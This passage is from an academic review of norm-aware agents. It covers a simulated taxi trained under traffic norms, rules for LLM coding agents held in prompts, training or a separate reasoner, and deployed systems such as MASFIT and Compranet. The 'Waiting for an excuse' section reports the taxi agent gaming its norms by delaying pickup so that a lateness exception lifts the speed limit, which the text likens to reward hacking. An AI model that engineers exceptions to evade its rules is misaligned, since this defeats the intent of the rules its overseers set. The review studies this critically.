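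Suppose the taxi has stopped on a city road next to an almost empty car park. The company's avatar argues that the vehicle is a taxi, which would exempt it from the ban on stopping. The police avatar argues that there is a parking space nearby, which defeats the exception. Nothing defeats the second argument, so the ban applies and the judge reports a violation. Alcaraz reports that this calculation takes an average of 6 milliseconds for a graph of 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks.

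The judge assesses only the actual outcome, so a careful action with an unlucky result counts as a violation. Over many attempts, the learner's estimates come to reflect how likely each outcome is. The judge also checks each norm separately and adds up the violations. It would therefore count one violation if the late reviewer gives a warning and two if the reviewer stays silent, although none of Alcaraz's taxi norms is a contrary-to-duty obligation.

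The tests use a taxi on a 10 by 10 grid of roads, pavements and walls. The taxi may not drive on the pavement, exceed the speed limit or stop on the road. It can collect one passenger directly from the road, which breaks the ban on stopping, or collect another from a parking space and lose 5 points. Each agent trained for two million steps.

| Version | What is different | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Every step costs time, and delivering the passenger earns 100 | 77 points out of a possible 79, with no violations |
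| B | Time costs nothing before pickup, and a pickup earns a bonus | 140.5 points out of 140.5, with no violations |
| C | An operator's override can reimpose the speed limit at random | The taxi obeys the override |
| D | The pavement offers a short cut | Depends on how strict the agent is |

The agent lost two points in version A because it could not tell when morning was about to end. In version D, Alcaraz compared the strict agent with one that accepts an expected number of violations slightly above the lowest achievable. With a tolerance of one violation, the second agent cut across the pavement and earned more. The tolerance restores some of a norm-aware agent's ability to break a rule when doing so is worthwhile. But the agent applies the tolerance afresh in each situation, so the procedure does not limit it to one violation per trip.

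### Waiting for an excuse

The perfect score in version B is a problem because the taxi breaks no norm but arranges for the speed limit not to apply. It waits until evening to collect its passenger, because a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counts as late, and lateness is an exception to the speed limit. Waiting carries no penalty in this version, and driving fast loses the taxi half a point per step instead of a full point.

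Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward in a way the designer did not intend. Neufeld had noticed a related gap. When a more important norm overrides another, the theorem prover counts following the more important one as full compliance, so the agent has no reason to avoid such conflicts. Someone driving a dying child to hospital shouldn't be penalised for speeding, but perhaps an agent whose own actions created the emergency should be. The theorem prover evaluates only the present situation, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

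The thesis proposes remedies and tests them separately on small decision problems. It also tests ARIA separately, on standard classification datasets, while the taxi experiments use arguments that Alcaraz supplied. Each part therefore has some supporting evidence, but these experiments don't test the whole pipeline from behavioural records to a compliant taxi. The taxi experiments also compare only two versions of the same architecture, so they don't show how much it improves on an ordinary penalty.

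After training, the operator can remove the avatars to keep each party's rules private, and reconnect them if an accident needs explaining. Without them, the taxi still has its estimates and, optionally, an on/off switch for each norm that the operator controls. It responds to these switches because it encountered them in training, but it cannot respond to a new norm, so it passes the outside test only for changes that the designer prepared it for.

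### Rules in a language model's prompt or training

A language model can read a new norm in ordinary language, so it seems to remove this limit. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, compare agents built on such models with earlier systems that stored their knowledge as explicit facts and rules. Users could tell those systems something new, and it stayed in the database. A language model instead stores its knowledge in the weights of a neural network and answers by generating a probable continuation of the text it receives.

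A coding agent might have a rule that it must never write an API key (a password for an online service) into a program. The developer can put this rule in the prompt, the text the model receives with each task. There it is easy to read and change, and the developer can add an exception in a sentence. But Bădică and colleagues explain that facts in a prompt affect only the current request or session, and the same is true of rules. The rule is also just more text for the model to continue from, so it makes compliant code more likely, but no separate step checks the code against it.

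The developer can instead train the model further on examples of acceptable code. The tendency to avoid API keys then persists across sessions without reminders. Bădică and colleagues call this the closest equivalent to changing a stored belief, but say it is costly and complex and alters the model itself. The developer can't read the rule in the trained model or delete it. Training can also change compliance with unrelated norms, as it did with Ye and Steinhardt's fine-tuned agents. If the developer trains with human ratings as rewards, the norm again reaches the model as a number, which may leave out the conditions and exceptions.

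The coding agent could in principle pass the outside test with a rule in its prompt, because changing the text can change what the agent does next. But passing once would not show that the agent will comply every time, whereas Neufeld's supervisor removes a forbidden move whatever the learner's estimates are.

### A separate component for norms

The third option is to keep the norms in a separate component, as explicit rules that a program can apply and a person can read. Bădică and colleagues note that people can trace how such a system reached a conclusion, but that it fails when a case falls outside its rules and that writing the rules by hand takes a lot of work.

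Pac-Man has five possible moves, so a supervisor can check all of them. A coding agent can produce an unlimited number of programs, and none is labelled "leaks an API key". The component that checks them must therefore first recognise the violation, as with the ban on discrimination in organ allocation.

Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*, propose a BDI agent for software teams that uses a language model for some of its work. The agent keeps its beliefs, goals and plans in the BDI language AgentSpeak. In one plan, the agent prompts the model to assess whether a task is feasible, then prompts it to write the code and saves the result. Each norm is a record with four fields: who has the duty, to whom, under what condition, and what must happen. For example, once the coding agent has finished a task,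 the testing agent must test the code for privacy leaks.

A component called the normative reasoner would apply the norms at three points. First, it would reject or revise goals that would violate a norm, such as storing user data that a privacy norm protects. It would then filter out plans that break a norm, such as one that writes API keys into the code. Finally, it would monitor the agent's actions, so that if a faulty library recorded users' IP addresses, the agent could remove them. Violations can also trigger new commitments, which are in practice contrary-to-duty obligations. For example, if the testing agent doesn't deliver its results, the system could assign the work to someone else or call in a human reviewer.

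As in Normative AgentSpeak(L), filtering plans prevents the agent from choosing to violate a norm. The filter can also miss violations when the plan is to ask a model for code, because the API key appears only after the model has answered. Dam and colleagues intend the reasoner to check the model's output as well, but don't explain how it would recognise a privacy leak there. If it used another language model, the check would have that model's error rate.

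The explicit rules do make some mistakes easy to find. In the published example, one rule is supposed to class a task as incomplete if the agent has just adopted it or is revising it, but the rule as written requires both. Anyone who compares the rule with its description can see the error and fix it by changing one symbol, which isn't possible with a tendency stored in a model's weights.

When Dam and colleagues described this system, they had built only the core of the individual agent, which links a language model to the agent's beliefs, goals, plans and memory. They still planned to implement normative reasoning among several agents, compare the agents with existing tools and study how developers work with them. The paper gives no measurements of compliance.

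*LLM-enabled Social Agents* (Gürcan and Challenger, 2026) describes a design that leaves more of the decision to the language model. Each agent has a structured persona description that sets out its role, values, goals and responsibilities, some parts of which stay fixed while others change with the situation. Norms and commitments are stored outside the model, and at each step the agent adds the relevant ones to the description. Norms therefore persist between sessions, but they still reach the model as part of a prompt. Gürcan and Challenger accept that a persona isn't enough and suggest adding mechanisms that enforce limits on what the agent does.

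They call their contribution conceptual rather than empirical and complain that research on such agents relies on custom prompts and one-off demonstrations. A useful experiment would give one model the same rule in its prompt, through training and through a separate filter, and then offer it a reward for breaking the rule. The experiment should also change the rule halfway through, because an agent that always followed the first version may be unable to follow the second.

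## Applications and the evidence behind them

Most of the evidence for these systems comes from the people who built them, and some kinds of evidence are stronger than others. A proof holds for a formal model under its assumptions. For example, N-2APL's scheduler is provably fast, but only for agents that know how long each plan takes. A prototype shows that a system can be implemented, usually for an invented scenario. A simulation can measure how often agents break norms, but the result depends on the behaviour the designer gave them. In a trial, the system has to cope with people who have their own goals. Lasting deployment shows that an organisation found the system worth running.

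### Eleven applications in 2013

In 2013, Singh, Arrott and colleagues collected eleven applications in *The Uses of Norms*. They describe all eleven as early-stage research, meant mostly to show the potential value of norms.

Several of the applications were only proposals. Serena Villata and Fabien Gandon considered programs that combine web data released under different licences. The standard format for query results allowed only one licence, so a program would have to attach the most restrictive one and withhold rights that the other licences grant. Bastin Tony Roy Savarimuthu and Hoa Khanh Dam wanted to infer the norms of open-source software projects from their records, treating an emailed complaint about a missing comment as a sanction. A program would have to understand the email, check the log for the comment, and find out whether other developers agreed with the complaint.

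Guido Governatori and Ho-Pun Lam built a prototype in which unmanned aircraft must cross a city map without colliding. When several aircraft head for the same point, each combines its right-of-way rules with information about nearby traffic, then turns or stops. About fifty rules were enough to describe the aircraft and the norms. Governatori and Lam call the outcome promising, but they give no collision rates and no comparison with an ordinary collision-avoidance program.

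The largest setting was the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a thirty-year, $400 million American project to share instruments and data among thousands of users. If two institutions agree to share resources, a researcher at one can use a laboratory at the other. Either institution may later withdraw, but a norm can forbid it to abort experiments already running. The developers had prototyped an agent that loads the rules for each role its user takes on, and they were beginning to introduce norms into the main software. They still needed ways to find conflicts between norms early and to judge compliance from the information each party can see.

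Tina Balke's case study was a network of mobile phones that share downloads over short-range links to save battery power. Each user gains by receiving data without passing any on, so the network needs some form of enforcement. But reporting a selfish user also drains the battery, and the reports could use more power than sharing saves. Phones capable of such sharing were in early tests, but the questions about norms remained open.

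Stephen Cranefield and Harko Verhagen reviewed research on virtual worlds, including a simulation of the ancient city of Uruk and monitors for the online world Second Life. They knew of no real virtual-world application that had yet used the field's technology.

### Fish auctions with remote bidders

MASFIT, a system that lets buyers bid in several Spanish fish markets at once, brought electronic institutions closer to real users. The price of a lot falls four times a second, which leaves little time for messages to travel. A buyer's agent therefore sends its price limit to a simpler agent running at the auction house, which bids when the price reaches that limit.

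*MASFIT* (Cuni, Esteva and colleagues, 2004) illustrates the system with one monitored run with two auction houses, Tarragona and Vilanova, and four buyer agents. Three of the agents ordered bids on the same lot, at 12, 12.50 and 10 euros. The run shows the parts working together. Cuni and colleagues also expected that more bidders would raise prices for fishermen and that buyers would save money by not sending representatives to each port. Testing this would require prices for similar lots with and without remote bidders.

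Noriega reports in *Fencing the Open Fields* that tests of user adoption of MASFIT were under way, and that commercial deployment depended on the business model of AUTEC, the firm that supplied the auction technology. In *Regulating Virtual Interactions*, Noriega calls MASFIT "a production system", which suggests regular use. No known record shows how many buyers used it, for how long, or how it affected prices, so the evidence supports the claim that it was tried but not that it stayed in use.

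There was demand for remote bidding. The trade publication World Fishing describes a commercial network in which buyers log in and see the supply and prices at every connected market. The network's developer had begun building such networks in the early 1990s, including one for three white-fish markets in Norway. World Fishing also reports that the French port of La Turballe replaced its auction system with one from a competitor, Pefa.com. The case for MASFIT therefore depends on what its software agents add to remote access, such as coordinating bids in several ports faster than a person could.

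Even a commercial success would say little about norm-aware agents, because MASFIT's software makes violations impossible.

### Water rights, contracts and human tissue

mWater is a model of a market in which farmers and other users trade rights to water. Each right is for a particular type of use, and its holder may use the water only for that purpose or one with a higher priority. The order is human consumption, agriculture, energy and recreation, so a farmer's water could supply a town but not a golf course. When the government declares a drought emergency, it suspends all the rights, though the local authority may still allow some trading.

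Noriega's account of mWater in the chapter by Singh and colleagues lists a crude prototype of the whole system, a fuller version of the trading part, and a simulator built on top of it. A policymaker can use the simulator to change the sanctions, subsidies or water supply and see the effects on waste, unmet demand and legal disputes. The chapter includes no results from the simulator, and any results would depend on how the simulated farmers behave. If the designer assumes that farmers take extra water whenever the gain exceeds the expected fine, the simulation will show that higher fines work, whether or not real farmers respond that way.

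ANTE is a prototype for electronic contracting. Fornara and colleagues explain that a contract in ANTE inherits default norms from a wider agreement unless the parties override them. For example, two firms whose general agreement requires delivery within ten days could sign a contract for one urgent order that requires it within three. The system records whether each firm meets its obligations, and other firms can use this record when choosing partners. The developers tested ANTE's adjustable penalties in experiments with agents, not in a trial with companies whose money was at stake.

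In medicine, Vázquez-Salceda, Padget and colleagues wrote *Formalizing an Electronic Institution for the distribution of Human Tissues* with co-authors from the tissue bank of a Barcelona hospital. People who knew tissue banking therefore helped to design the model, but their involvement doesn't establish that the hospital used the system to distribute tissue.

### Systems in regular use

Compranet, the Mexican federal government's procurement system, is the clearest case of lasting deployment. According to Noriega, it had a prototype in 1995, was deployed gradually from 1996 and was fully operational by about 2002. The law requires federal ministries and state-owned companies, including the oil company Pemex, to use it for purchases and building contracts.

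Compranet publishes each call for bids, enforces the deadlines, keeps bids secret until the award and then publishes the winning bid. It also stores the documents for audits and appeals. An appeal can force the agency to repeat the procurement. Software therefore regiments the basic procedure, while people judge many possible violations of the law.

No software agents take part in running Compranet, although some suppliers use agents to find suitable calls and some authorities use them to audit contracts. The system's aims included greater transparency and lower transaction costs. Years of compulsory use show that it could handle the work, but evidence that it achieved these aims would require figures such as prices and numbers of bidders before and after its introduction.

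Singh and colleagues include a smaller working system, described by Rob Christiaanse and Joris Hulstijn. A Dutch public agency buys taxi-bus transport for elderly and disabled people, and each month the transport company sends an invoice with a file of trips. A script checks that every passenger was eligible and that the totals agree. If passengers requested 1,000 trips, cancelled 60 and missed 40, the file should contain 900 completed trips. The company could still invent a consistent set of trips, so the contract also requires an outside auditor to give a yearly opinion on the systems that produce the data.

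Christiaanse and Hulstijn argue that such checks make auditing cheaper. Auditors use this formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that an error arises, control risk is the chance that the organisation's own checks miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. If the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5%, and inherent risk and control risk are each 50%, detection risk can be at most 20%. If automated checks reduce control risk to 20%, detection risk can rise to 50%, so the auditor needs to do less manual testing. The argument is plausible, but Christiaanse and Hulstijn report no measured savings.

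| System | Setting | Strongest evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmanned aircraft | Invented city map | Prototype | About fifty rules describe the behaviour |
| mWater | Market for water rights | Prototype and simulator | No policy results in the 2013 chapter |
| ANTE | Electronic contracts | Prototype and experiments | Adjustable penalties tested |
| MASFIT | Spanish fish auctions | User tests under way | No usage or price figures found |
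| Invoice checks | Dutch patient transport | Working system | Monthly checks, no measured savings |
| Compranet | Mexican procurement | Lasting deployment | Compulsory use, no agents in its operation |

Both systems in regular use apply explicit rules to people and organisations, and neither depends on an agent that weighs norms against its own goals.

### Explicit norms and compiled-in rules

In the chapter by Singh and colleagues, Frank Dignum uses a driving simulator to explain why a programmer might give an agent explicit norms instead of writing the rules directly into its plans. A learner who turns right without checking for bicycles should face the consequences, and Dignum concedes that the simulator can arrange this without an explicit norm. But the learner can make the same mistake when changing lanes or returning to a lane after overtaking. If the designer links all these situations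 to one norm, the simulator can track how often the learner breaks it and provide more practice.

Dignum thinks explicit norms matter even more for the other characters on the road, who should break rules believably. For example, a child might chase a ball into the street near a park, but not onto a motorway. A programmer can script each incident, but a character that weighs the rule against its own goals could break it without being scripted to.

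In *Engineering Open Environments with Electronic Institutions* (2004), Arcos, Esteva and colleagues say that their tools shorten development, but they give no measurements of the time saved. Their software can load a revised set of institutional rules without new code. Any time saved is only on the institution's side, so the owner of a trading agent with the old rules compiled in would still have to rewrite the agent.

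Whether explicit norms are worth the effort depends partly on how often the rules change. Suppose they add 30 days to the time it takes to build a system but cut the time for each rule change from four days to one. It would take ten changes to recover the extra time. A fish auction that has kept the same rules for decades might never make that many. Rao and Georgeff's air-combat developers reported a large saving from explicit plans, but they were changing tactics rather than norms.

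A fair test would compare an agent that has its rules compiled in with one that represents the same rules as explicit norms, using the same tasks for both. It would measure goals achieved, violations, computing time and the work needed to change a rule. The evaluations of norm-aware BDI agents described earlier include no such test.

Neufeld's Pac-Man experiments come closer, but they only compare ways of constraining a learner. A hand-written player that never attacked a blue ghost might have done just as well. Criado and Such ran much larger simulations, but their robots didn't reason about norms.

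These studies also don't share a benchmark. A score in Pac-Man can't be compared with one from a flood evacuation or a simulated advertising market, so even good results don't show which design a programmer should choose.

### Why few systems reached users

Singh and colleagues conclude that deploying any of their approaches would take substantial effort, mostly to capture the details of the domain. Dignum's traffic example shows why. The general limit in a Dutch town is 50 km/h, but a sign can raise it to 70, so a programmer might add a rule that signs take priority. On a motorway with a sign for 100, that rule would let a truck drive at 100, although its limit is still 80. Dignum complains that deontic logic has plenty of theory about combining and ranking norms but that little work has made this theory usable in software.

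He also blames commercial pressure. He took part in the early design of a game to train crews to fight fires on ships, and found that thinking about norms raised the right questions about which scenarios the crews needed. Then money ran short and, on his account, the developers returned to familiar methods because they couldn't risk unfamiliar ones on a tight budget. He considers the resulting game rather static.

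MASFIT needed legal and financial arrangements as well as software. Noriega explains that the markets had to pay fishermen even if a remote buyer defaulted, so each buyer had to provide a credit line or other guarantee. The technology supplier had to accept penalties if the system failed. The supplier would also enforce the auction rules while providing agents to some bidders, which Noriega says makes it harder to separate running the market from buying in it.

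Compranet had a government office that could make participation compulsory, whereas a group of independent fish markets has no comparable authority over its buyers. Officials rewrote the procurement regulations to describe how the system worked. Noriega believes running the system from one central site made adoption easier, though it also concentrated the risk of technical and political failure.

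Noriega is more optimistic about two systems that grew out of mWater, one for trading waste products and one for sharing innovations. Both had commercial backing in 2013, and he calls a normative multi-agent approach "unavoidable" if such systems are to be effective. Compranet casts doubt on this because it regulates a national market with conventional software and human judgement. Norm-aware agents would have a clearer advantage where decisions come too fast for people and breaking a rule is sometimes justified. Fish auctions require such fast decisions, but MASFIT does not allow agents to break rules.
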